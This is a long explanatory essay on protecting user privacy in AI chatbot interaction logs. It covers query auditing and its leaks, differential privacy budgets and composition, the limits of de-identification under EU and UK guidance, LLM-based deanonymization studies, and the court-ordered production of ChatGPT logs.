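Trackers exploit the fact that a minimum count applies to each answer separately. Query refusal addresses this weakness. The custodian keeps every query and answer, and before answering a new query, checks whether all the answers together would reveal anyone's record. After telling the man in Ashby that 212 people in the county asked about misoprostol, the custodian would refuse to give him the same count with his neighbour left out.

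How the custodian checks this depends on the type of query. A maximum query asks for the largest value in a group. For example, a regulator might ask for the largest number of unsafe answers that any one user received. If the answer is 9 for Ana and Ben but 4 for Ana and Carla, then Ana received at most 4, so Ben must have received 9. Either Ana or Carla could have received 4.

*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives the general rule, which comes from the computer scientists Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan. For each person, the custodian finds the lowest answer to any query that included them. The person can't have received more than that. An answer exposes someone if they are the only member of the group who could have received that many.

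### How a refusal can reveal a value

Suppose Ana received 2 unsafe answers, Ben 5 and Carla 9. Someone asks for the maximum among all three, and the custodian answers 9, which could belong to any of them. The person then asks for the maximum among Ana and Ben. The true answer is 5, which would show that Carla had the 9, so the custodian refuses.

But the person asking can work out what a refusal means:

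| Maximum among Ana and Ben | What the answer would reveal | Custodian's response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | At least one of them received 9 | Answers |
| Less than 9 | Carla received 9 | Refuses |

The custodian refuses only if Carla received 9, so the refusal reveals her number just as the answer would have. If the first answer had been Ben's number, the asker could have learned that by leaving him out instead. A minimum count wouldn't help, because the asker could do the same with a group of 300 people and then the same group without Carla.

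In another example, which Shmatikov credits to Nissim, a refusal reveals three values. An asker learns that three people's numbers add up to 15, then asks for the largest. The answer would expose someone only if it were 5, since all three numbers would then have to be 5. So if the custodian refuses to answer, the asker learns that all three are 5.

### Deciding without looking at the records

In *Simulatable auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a way to stop refusals from leaking information. The custodian decides whether to refuse using only the new query, the earlier queries and their answers, without consulting the records. The asker has the same information and could simulate the decision themselves, so they learn nothing new from a refusal.

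The custodian considers every answer that is still possible and refuses if any would expose someone. Once the custodian has given 9 as the maximum for all three people, the maximum among Ana and Ben could still be anything from 0 to 9, and any answer below 9 would expose Carla as the one who received 9. The custodian therefore refuses whether or not Carla received 9.

This means refusing many harmless queries. If Ben had received 9, the custodian could have safely given the maximum among Ana and Ben, but would still have had to refuse.

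The problem is much worse for counts of yes-or-no facts, which auditors of an interaction log need most. Before answering any count, the custodian must consider that everyone in the group may have done the thing, or that nobody did, because either answer would reveal what every member did. A custodian who applied the rule strictly would refuse question A even if it were the first query.

Shmatikov suggests that for this kind of data the custodian should consider the actual records, but then refusals can leak information again. A custodian could instead ignore very unlikely answers, such as all 1,000,000 users having received the unsafe advice. This would make the system usable, but its safety would depend on the custodian's estimates of what is likely.

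### Why the check is hard to compute

Yes-or-no facts also make it harder to check what earlier answers reveal. Suppose the custodian has given three counts of people who asked about misoprostol:

```
Ana + Ben + Carla  =  1
Ben + Dev          =  1
Ana + Dev          =  1
```

These equations have only one solution, because each person's value is 0 or 1. The last two equations show that Ana and Ben have the same value, and it can't be 1, because then the first count would be at least 2. So Ana and Ben did not ask, and Carla and Dev did. A custodian who checked the answers with ordinary algebra would have missed this, because the equations have many solutions when the values can be any number.

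Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that determining whether a set of counts reveals anyone's yes-or-no value is coNP-complete. A method that did this quickly in every case would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork cites this difficulty, along with the leaks from refusals, as a reason not to rely on checking queries and refusing the unsafe ones.

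Some checks can be fast even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Abowd and colleagues solved equations of this kind for census blocks, and a custodian could use similar software on small groups. But a service with 1,000,000 users would have to repeat the check for every new query, against a growing list of answers, and some checks might never finish.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan also give a faster test for counts. It looks for pairs of people who belong to exactly the same groups, where only one of them did the thing being counted. Swapping their values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't show which of them did it. If everyone belongs to such a pair, the answers reveal nobody's value. But this test rejects some safe sets of answers, and because it uses the real values, a refusal based on it could leak information.

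Even a perfect calculation would not account for what the asker already knows. If the custodian reports that exactly one of Ana and Ben asked about misoprostol, a stranger can't tell which of them did, but Ana can because she knows whether she asked.

### When askers pool their answers

A custodian who checks each asker's history separately can't stop two people from sharing their answers. The man in Ashby could request the count for the whole county from his own account and have a friend request the same count without the neighbour, and neither history would contain anything suspicious.

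Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, studied a similar weakness in services that search a customer's documents to answer questions. Some designs add noise to the search scores to limit what each account can learn. For one common type of noise, Burnat shows that when accounts pool their answers, the group's limit grows with the square root of the number of accounts. The limit for ten accounts is about 3.2 times the limit for one, and for fifty it is about 7 times. Exact answers need far less pooling, and two can be enough to reveal private information.

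The custodian could check each query against all earlier queries from anyone. That would stop the man and his friend, but one person's query could then block another's. If a researcher has already obtained the count for the county, a regulator who needs the county count excluding Ashby may be refused. Someone who wanted to obstruct an investigation could ask overlapping questions first.

A shared query history also creates a new leak. Dwork, Naor and Vadhan (2012) point out in *The Privacy of the Analyst and the Power of the State* that a response to one person can reveal other people's questions if it depends on them. They mention the risk of alerting criminals to a police investigation. A user whose single harmless-looking question is refused can infer that someone else has been asking about the same people.

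A custodian can most easily control the pooling of answers if it deals with a few named institutions that have agreed not to share them. These agreements can't stop others from combining answers that a regulator or researcher publishes.

### Uses for minimum counts and query checks

Both rules still work against people who make mistakes or don't try very hard. A minimum count blocks a curious employee who types a former partner's name into a counting tool. It also stops a regulator from accidentally publishing a table that shows one affected user in Ashby, provided someone also checks the totals. Getting around the rule takes some planning and leaves a trail of odd queries.

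A custodian can search for that trail afterwards. Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, in *Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database*, describe a system that records every query and can later list those that used a particular piece of data. Recording the queries slows the database only slightly. If the neighbour complained, the custodian could list the queries that covered her record and find two that differed only by her account. This search can use the real records without leaking anything through refusals, because the askers already have their answers. It can't undo the disclosure, but employees who know about such searches have a reason not to try.

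## Differential privacy and the privacy budget

With differential privacy, the custodian adds random noise to every answer and keeps a running total of how much all the answers together could reveal about any one user. Minimum counts and query refusal instead keep the answers exact and rely on identifying dangerous queries. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) sets out the definition of differential privacy and the basic methods, updating the 2006 paper that introduced them.

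### The definition

Take two logs, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a particular user's data and the other does not. Let M be the procedure that the custodian uses to turn a log into a noisy answer. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set S of possible answers,

```
Pr[ M(D) is in S ]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) is in S ]  +  δ
```

The same must hold when D and D′ are swapped. The probabilities come only from the custodian's noise, so the definition requires no assumptions about how users behave.

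If δ is 0, one user's data can make any given answer at most e^ε times as likely. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, an increase of 10.5%. When ε is 5, the factor is about 148, and an answer could be strong evidence about one person. When ε is 0, the answers don't depend on the log, so they are useless.

δ allows for rare failures. It has to be very small, because a procedure that published each user's full record with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition even with ε at 0. With 1,000,000 users and a δ of one in a million, that procedure would expose one user on average. Dwork and colleagues therefore want δ to be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of people in the data.

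The guarantee holds whatever the asker already knows, because the inequality covers every possible pair of logs. Suppose the man in Ashby has obtained every user's record except his neighbour's, and thinks it equally likely that she did or didn't ask about misoprostol. One answer at ε = 0.1 can multiply the odds by at most 1.105, which would raise his estimate from 50% to 52.5%. His two overlapping counts together can raise it to at most 55%, whereas exact answers to the same two counts made him certain.

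### Noise for a count

Adding or removing one user changes a count of users by at most 1. Dwork and colleagues call the largest change that one person can make to an answer its sensitivity, and they match the noise to it. For a count, the custodian can draw the noise y from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides:

```
density of y  =  (ε/2) · e^(−ε|y|)
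```

Suppose the true count is 212 with the neighbour's data and 211 without it. To publish some answer t, the custodian must have drawn noise of t − 212 in the first case and t − 211 in the second. Dividing one density by the other gives

```
e^(−ε|t − 212|) / e^(−ε|t − 211|)  =  e^( ε(|t − 211| − |t − 212|) )  ≤  e^ε
```

The last step works because the distance from any number t to 211 is at most 1 more than its distance to 212. The inverse ratio has the same upper bound, so the count satisfies the definition with δ = 0. If one user could change the answer by up to 5, the noise would have to be five times as wide.

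*Securing Dynamic Data*, by Henzinger and Safavi, gives the chance that the noise exceeds t/ε in either direction as e^(−t), which is about 5% when t is 3. At ε = 0.1, the noise therefore stays within ±30 in about 95% of cases. The noise is just as large for a log of 1,000 users as for one of 1,000,000.

This makes question A easy to answer if the custodian first decides how to count. Suppose it counts each affected user only in the week of their first unsafe answer. Removing a user then changes one weekly figure by 1, so the custodian can publish the whole series with a total ε of 0.1. If it counted users in every week they received an unsafe answer, one user could change all five figures below, and the same noise would give a total ε of 0.5.

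| Week | True number of newly affected users | A possible published figure | 30 as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,310 | 1,304 | 2% |
| 2 | 1,420 | 1,431 | 2% |
| 3 | 890 | 909 | 3% |
| 4 | 377 | 373 | 8% |
| 5 | 3 | −10 | 1,000% |

There is a 23% chance that at least one of the five figures is off by more than 30. An error of that size would hardly affect a regulator's view of the first three weeks. In week 5, however, the count is small relative to the noise, so the regulator can tell that the fault had faded but not whether it had stopped. The same problem arises in any breakdown with small groups, because noise of a fixed size distorts their figures most. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists this as a hazard of the method.

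The custodian can replace the −10 with 0, or add up the weeks, without using any more ε. Dwork and colleagues prove that no computation on a differentially private answer can weaken the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the log again. This property, called post-processing, also covers attackers, who can feed the published figures into a linear program or compare them with other data for as long as they like without weakening the guarantee. Similarly, a regulator can usually get the answer to question B from the published series without using more ε.

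### Adding up the cost

When a custodian answers several queries, their ε values add up. This is the simplest form of composition, the way privacy guarantees combine, and it makes a privacy budget possible. The custodian fixes a total ε for the log, subtracts each answer's ε, and stops answering when nothing is left. The values add up regardless of who receives the answers, so if one budget covers everyone, a person gains nothing by having a friend ask one of their questions.

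By simple addition, 100 queries at ε = 0.1 cost 10. That is a weak guarantee, because e^10 is about 22,000. But the sum assumes that every answer is as revealing as it could possibly be, and that all of them point the same way. In practice some noisy answers suggest that the neighbour asked about the drug and others suggest that she didn't, and they partly cancel out. The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of this. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it as follows for k queries that each cost ε:

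```
total ε  =  ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′))  +  k · ε · (e^ε − 1)
```

The first term allows for chance swings, which grow with the square root of the number of queries. The second allows for the small amount that each answer reveals on average. δ′ is the probability that the total goes over this limit anyway. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, use a tighter version, with a second term about half as large. With δ′ at one in a million and ε = 0.1 per query, the totals are:

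| Queries | Simple addition | Advanced theorem | Tighter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |

The advanced theorem gives a higher total than simple addition for fewer than 35 queries and a lower one from 35 onward. A δ′ of one in a million is less risky than it may look for a log with 1,000,000 users, because a failure here means that the total for 100 queries exceeds 6.3, not that someone's record is published. The total still can't exceed 10, because simple addition remains valid. If a custodian prefers a δ′ of one in a billion, the total rises to 7.5.

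The same arithmetic explains why the attack on Diffix worked. Each answer with Laplace noise of standard deviation 4 adds about 0.35 to the privacy loss, so 3,500 such answers would bring the total to more than 1,200 by simple addition. To keep the total at 10, a custodian would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 500 to each answer, and Cohen and Nissim could then have learned almost nothing about their 73 loans.

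However, this protection limits how many useful answers auditors can get from the log. If the total ε is 1 and auditors want 1,000 answers, simple addition leaves 0.001 for each, and the noise ranges up to 3,000 in either direction. The advanced composition theorem reduces that to about 500, which is still too much for most weekly figures. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) accept that any data will eventually run out of useful answers, and say the research aims to postpone that point. Other methods face the limit too, since Dinur and Nissim's result applies to every way of answering such queries.

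### Investigators who change their plans

An investigator rarely knows all her questions in advance. She might take a rough look at 50 possible causes of the dosage error, using an ε of 0.01 for each, and then use a much larger ε for the two that stand out. Both composition theorems let her choose each query after seeing earlier answers, but the standard advanced theorem requires her to fix the number of queries and the ε of each at the start.

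Rogers and colleagues studied what happens without that restriction. They define a privacy filter, a rule that tracks the ε values as they come in and stops the answers before the total passes a preset budget. With simple addition, the filter only has to stop before the sum exceeds the budget. Putting the ε values used so far into the advanced formula doesn't work in the same way. The formula limits the chance of a large privacy loss after a fixed number of queries, but an asker who can stop at any time can wait for an unusually revealing run of answers and stop there.

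They found a valid filter with nearly the same growth as the advanced theorem but larger constants. Whitehouse and colleagues later removed most of that difference, and their filter would allow the 100 queries in the table within a budget of 5.8. Auditors can therefore follow the evidence while using almost no extra privacy budget. A custodian still has to check that its accounting method has been proven valid for this setting, because *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that a natural filter for one of the more precise methods can fail when askers choose their privacy parameters as they go.

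Rogers and colleagues also considered a privacy odometer, which tracks the privacy loss so far without a preset budget. They proved that an odometer must sometimes give a looser bound than a filter. A custodian therefore does better to set a budget before the investigation starts than to measure the privacy loss afterward.

### Logs that keep growing

The dosage figures so far describe a fault that has ended. While a fault is continuing, a regulator may want a running total of affected users that the custodian updates every day or hour. Researchers call this setting continual observation. Someone added to the total on Monday is also counted in every later total, so each update reveals a little more about them.

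Henzinger and Safavi compare several designs. The custodian could add fresh noise to each running total, but then one person affects every update, and the privacy budget must be divided among all of them. It is better to add noise to each day's count of new cases and sum the noisy counts. Each person then affects only one noisy count, although the errors accumulate each day.

The tree mechanism reduces the noise that accumulates in a running total by storing noisy counts for blocks of days. Over eight days, it keeps one count for each day, each pair of days, each half and the whole period. The total after day 7 is the sum of three noisy counts: days 1 to 4, days 5 and 6, and day 7. However, each day belongs to four blocks, so each block gets only a quarter of the budget.

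With a total ε of 0.1, and each user counted only once, the standard deviation of the error comes out as follows:

| Method | After about 64 daily updates | After about 4,096 hourly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every total | 905 | 57,900 |
| Sum of noisy counts for each period | 113 | 905 |
| Tree mechanism | up to 242 | up to 637 |

For two months of daily updates, the plain sum of noisy counts is the best choice. The tree is better for long series because its error grows with powers of the logarithm of the number of updates rather than with the square root. In either case, the guarantee covers one event at one point in time. It fully protects a user only if the custodian counts each user once, as in this example. Someone who adds an event every day gets much less protection.

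### What the guarantee covers

Every value of ε applies to a unit of privacy, which is the data by which the two logs in the definition differ. The unit can be one message, one conversation, or everything from one user. A custodian can truthfully advertise ε = 0.1 in all three cases, but the protection offered is very different in each.

Suppose the unit is one conversation. Dwork and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records that change, so a user with 200 conversations has a guarantee of 200 × 0.1 = 20, which corresponds to a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. If all 200 of her conversations mention misoprostol, they add 200 to the count of conversations that mention it, and the noise in that count rarely exceeds 30. Someone who knows roughly what the count would have been without her can tell that it includes her conversations. She can still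 deny having had any particular conversation, but that does little to help her if she wanted to hide that she asked about the drug at all.

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google Research that summarises chatbot conversations with a formal privacy guarantee. The system's total ε is the sum of the amounts used for grouping the conversations, computing the group sizes and choosing keywords. Its definition of privacy compares two logs that differ by one conversation, so heavy users are less well protected than the stated ε suggests.

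A custodian can repair this by capping what each user contributes. If it counts at most 5 conversations from any account and widens the noise fivefold, then ε = 0.1 covers the whole account. The cost is a choice between missing data and extra noise. Suppose that, among the 4,000 affected users, 3,900 had two unsafe conversations each, 95 had ten and 5 had 200, which makes 9,750 in all. A count of unsafe conversations, with ε = 0.1 for each user, would look like this:

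| Conversations counted per user | Count before noise | Conversations left out | Noise in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 4,000 | 5,750 | within 30 |
| At most 2 | 8,000 | 1,750 | within 60 |
| At most 10 | 8,800 | 950 | within 300 |
| At most 200 | 9,750 | 0 | within 6,000 |

A cap of 10 works best here, but the custodian can't learn that from the real data without revealing something about the heaviest users. It has to guess, use old or public data, or use part of the privacy budget to choose the cap. The cap also leaves out conversations from the people who asked most often, who may be in the most danger. When the question allows it, counting users instead of conversations avoids the problem, because each user counts only once.

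Some organisations compromise by protecting only what a user did within a set period. According to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Google's Community Mobility Reports use a day, and LinkedIn has used a month. If a custodian gives each month's log a new budget of ε = 1, the guarantee for a person who uses the service all year is ε = 12. Deleting the old logs doesn't lower that total, because the published answers remain.

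The same work describes a release whose designers protected single actions, but chose the noise so that 99% of users also had a stated guarantee for everything they did. The most active 1% had weaker protection. An odd weakness of this design is that adding inactive users to the data pushes more active users into that 1%, even though their own activity hasn't changed.

Even a per-user guarantee usually applies to each account rather than each person. Someone with three accounts counts as three users, and a family that shares an account counts as one.

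### What can still leak

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. Like Abowd and colleagues, Dwork and Roth count an inference as a breach only if it depends on the person's own data. This is a sensible rule for medical research, where a finding that smoking causes cancer may raise a smoker's insurance premiums whether or not he took part. It is less reassuring for the clinic whose 60 users all asked about misoprostol. With noise of up to 30, the published figures would still suggest that most people at that address had asked, and a reader could infer that anyone seen going in probably had too.

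Protecting someone's privacy is harder when several people's records describe them. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that removing someone's own record does not remove the evidence about them if other records depend on theirs. AI agents make this common, since an agent that manages email stores what other people wrote. Suppose ten colleagues use such agents, and one of them would email the rest if Maya were pregnant. A count of users whose logs mention her pregnancy would be 10 if she is pregnant and 0 if she isn't, even if Maya has no account. At ε = 0.1, the answer could raise someone's estimate that she is pregnant from 50% to 73%. At ε = 1, the noise rarely exceeds 3, so the answer reveals whether she is pregnant.

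Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee comparing what people believe before and after seeing an answer requires assumptions about their starting beliefs. Their own guarantee compares answers computed with a person's data to answers computed without it, and Maya's data was never included. Whether that counts as protecting her depends on what one thinks privacy is for. A custodian who wants to cover her could protect users in groups of ten, which requires ten times the noise, but would need to know how many logs mention the same person.

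The guarantee also does not protect users from the custodian, who still holds the exact log and sees every true answer. The NIST guidelines note that differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data if someone hacks the server. In the local model, each user's device adds noise before sending anything, so the custodian never receives the true data. This is unworkable for a chatbot, which has to read the prompt to reply, and it would also be far less accurate. If each of the 1,000,000 users randomly altered their own yes-or-no answer at ε = 0.1, the estimated count would have a standard deviation of about 10,000, compared with 14 when the custodian adds the noise.

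### Choosing ε

Critics are right that mathematics doesn't determine a value for ε, which Dwork and colleagues describe as "a parameter chosen by policy". The same is true of a minimum count, such as 10 or 50, but of the two, only ε limits what someone can learn. People have set ε in very different ways.

The US Census Bureau based its privacy budget on the accuracy its users needed. In 2021, after users complained that earlier test versions were too noisy, it set a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting tables of the 2020 census. That ε allows the odds of a guess about a person to change by a factor of more than 300 million, which is a very weak guarantee. But this limit describes the worst case, and the Bureau's new method still defeated most of Abowd and colleagues' attack on the most exposed group, though a better attack might succeed.

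Google's mobility reports used an ε of 2.64, much lower than the census figure, but the unit was one day of one user's data. For someone who appeared in the reports every day for a year, simple addition gives a total of about 960. Comparing ε values without their units is meaningless, and *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports that existing public lists of deployments don't always state the unit clearly.

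Many practitioners rely on precedent. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) built a searchable register of 21 real deployments, out of at least 42 that an earlier survey had found, and asked 16 practitioners to use it to plan a new one. The participants copied choices from similar cases but disagreed about what made a case similar. Precedent is a poor guide for interaction logs because what people tell a chatbot is much more revealing than travel patterns or census answers. The register is more useful for what it makes custodians disclose. Its fuller entries state the unit of privacy along with ε, and the most detailed ones explain how a budget is divided among analysts and whether the guarantee assumes they don't share answers.

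For the dosage error, the custodian could set both an accuracy target and a privacy limit. If the regulator can tolerate errors of 100 in the weekly figures, an ε of 0.03 keeps the noise within that range in 95% of cases. The custodian might also decide that all the answers together should never take a well-informed snoop from 50% to more than 73% certain about any user, which corresponds to a total ε of 1. If the ε values are simply added, the custodian can release 33 series at that accuracy. If the investigation needs 300, the custodian will have to accept larger errors, weaker protection or fewer questions.

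## Transcripts with names removed

Noisy counts can't show why the model gave unsafe dosage advice. Someone has to read conversations to answer question C, about the kinds of request that led to the error. An obvious compromise is to remove the names first.

De-identification means removing names and other direct identifiers, such as email addresses and account numbers. Re-identification means linking a de-identified record back to a person. Suppose the neighbour in Ashby was one of the 4,000 affected users, and software has removed her name and town from her conversation. She still mentions that she runs a bakery, had a hip operation in March, and wants to know how much misoprostol to take with her arthritis tablets. Many people in Ashby would recognise her. The custodian could delete those details too, but if the error appears only when people mention arthritis tablets, the safety team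 would lose its evidence.

### When de-identified data is anonymous

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous data, but it does apply to data about anyone who is identifiable. A person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, even without learning their name. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft, set out the three criteria that Anthropic borrowed for its threat model:

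| Criterion | Data passes if | The neighbour's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No combination of details is unique to one person | Fails, because probably no other user in the file runs a bakery and had a hip operation in March |
| No linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | Fails if, for example, the bakery's website mentions her operation |
| No inference | Nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about a particular person that could affect them | Fails, because a reader who recognises her learns that she asked about misoprostol |

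Like Abowd and colleagues' definition of a breach, the third criterion ignores conclusions that don't depend on the person's own data.

Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the custodian has to consider whether anyone could realistically identify the person. Transcripts will usually need this analysis because the EDPB treats everything known to come from one person as a single record, and long records are likely to be unique. The whole file counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. But an attacker has to be reasonably confident of a match, so a correct guess doesn't count as identification if they can't distinguish it from their wrong ones.

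Whether transcripts are personal data also depends on who holds them. The same transcripts can be personal data for the custodian, which can trace them to accounts, and anonymous for an independent research institute that can't. This distinction doesn't extend to companies working on the custodian's behalf, so an audit firm that the custodian hires and instructs would be handling personal data even if its own staff couldn't identify anyone.

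A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal ban. The EDPB also tells companies not to call data "de-identified" if people can still be identified. Engineers often use the word to mean only that identifiers have been removed, so a custodian that uses it in a privacy notice may mislead users.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a more practical test. Under its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which is under review because of a 2025 law, a custodian must consider whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. This intruder is reasonably competent, can use public records, social media and AI chatbots, and may question people who know the person. Examples of such intruders include journalists, stalkers and estranged partners.

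A privacy test is an attempt to extract personal information from a release. The custodian can run one itself or hire outsiders to do it, and independent attackers can also run one. The ICO expects stronger protection for a public release than for a release to a defined group, whose access the custodian can control.

The EDPB warns custodians not to assume that nobody would bother to identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification attacks quicker and cheaper.

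### Inferring traits from redacted histories

A reader who can't name the writer of a transcript may still be able to infer a lot about them. Zaman and Garimella (*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, 2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country.

A language model, Llama 3.3, first searched all 1,242,109 messages for personal information and flagged 34.5% of them. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, and about 4% concerned physical health. Only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender. The median user first disclosed something personal 14% of the way through their history.

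The researchers then removed messages in which users described themselves directly, with phrases such as "as a single mother", and asked the same model to infer the traits of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the model finds more of a group's members and wrongly includes fewer other people.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
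|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The country score is less impressive than it looks because Brazilians were identifiable mostly by writing in Portuguese. The paper is also inconsistent about the redaction. Its introduction describes software that removed names of people and places, but its methods section mentions that software only as a tool for measuring disclosure. The filter that removed messages looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so some place names may have remained. The gender score is better evidence because the filter did target statements about gender.

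The model's errors followed stereotypes. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the 360 women, often because it treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age group, and it placed many Pakistani users in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. If an auditor used such a model to break down the dosage error by gender, it would count many of the affected women as men.

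Inferring someone's traits does not necessarily identify them. Knowing that someone is a Nigerian man under 25 leaves millions of candidates, and under the EDPB's third criterion an inference matters only if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. But traits can identify someone to a reader like the employer with 80 staff on the chat service, if only one of those staff is a Brazilian woman.

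### Putting names to transcripts

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. An AI tool called Anthropic Interviewer had conducted the interviews. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the 125 scientists among the participants. A language model found 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and an AI agent with web search then looked for the publications.

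The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li confirmed six by hand. Some of the matches were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have one author. The others were papers, which narrowed the search to their authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

Li told Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent may justify publishing the interviews, but it doesn't make them anonymous. Users of a chat service usually haven't given such consent to an audit.

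In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used a different agent to try to identify people from the same interviews. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had discussed past research, and the researchers judged nine to be correct. They couldn't be certain, because nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the right answers.

To test the agent against known answers, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News (a discussion site popular with programmers) who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, web links and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent the summary. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

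In another experiment, the attacker tried to match Hacker News accounts to a set of LinkedIn profiles. When the researchers tuned the system so that 99% of its matches were correct, it matched 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older method that didn't use language models. It did much worse at linking the same person's posts in different film forums on Reddit, matching 2.8% at the same precision. Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but that the work would have taken too many hours to be worthwhile for most people's accounts.

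These success rates may not carry over to ordinary chatbot users. The interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a research project, and publications are easy to search. People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide. Someone with little presence online would be harder to identify, at least for a stranger. But the results are strong enough that a custodian shouldn't assume transcripts are anonymous just because software has removed the names.

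Everyday queries can also identify people. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of them. OpenAI (2025) cited this example in a court filing when it tried to avoid giving 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the newspaper.

### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs

The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly because they say ChatGPT reproduces their work. They first asked the court for a sample of 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, which OpenAI would de-identify. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about whether the publishers would receive the whole sample.

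OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations and hand over only the relevant ones. It would have looked for agreed search terms and for runs of words that also appeared in the publishers' articles. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, would be relevant. Software would have sorted the rest by type, and the publishers would have received the aggregate results without the text.

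On 7 November the magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang (2025), ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She later explained that even conversations unrelated to the publishers' work were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. She relied on three safeguards for users: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order, which limits who can see the evidence and how they can use it.

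OpenAI objected that its software wasn't designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as medical details or confidential source code. The users weren't parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI also cited a 2010 ruling, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court found that a judge should have limited the disclosure of wiretapped calls to relevant conversations. The court considered a protective order insufficient because the other side would still hear the calls.

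District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found that she had weighed privacy adequately and had no duty to choose the least burdensome method. He distinguished the wiretap case because those callers had been recorded secretly. ChatGPT users, by contrast, had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, he wrote in a passage that the law firm Pearl Cohen quotes.

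Stein checked the rulings for legal error and did not decide which method was best. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that the rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He didn't have to decide whether the logs were anonymous in the EDPB's sense, so the case is weak evidence that they were.

There was a good argument against letting OpenAI do the searching. The National Law Review notes that a party that controls the search tools also controls what counts as a match, and the other side may be unable to tell what the search missed. For example, a search for identical strings of words could overlook a close paraphrase. This is a reason to let the auditor test and improve the search, but it doesn't show that the auditor must receive every conversation.

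The protective order protects users more than de-identification does, because it restrains people who might try to identify them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports the newspapers' argument that their lawyers and experts had followed the confidentiality rules for two years and had no need to know who the users were. OpenAI replied that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. The order doesn't change what the lawyers and experts can read, and it gives little protection if someone steals the files.

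On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as anonymous and recently discovered, and reports that the parties would discuss privacy measures in a confidential conference.

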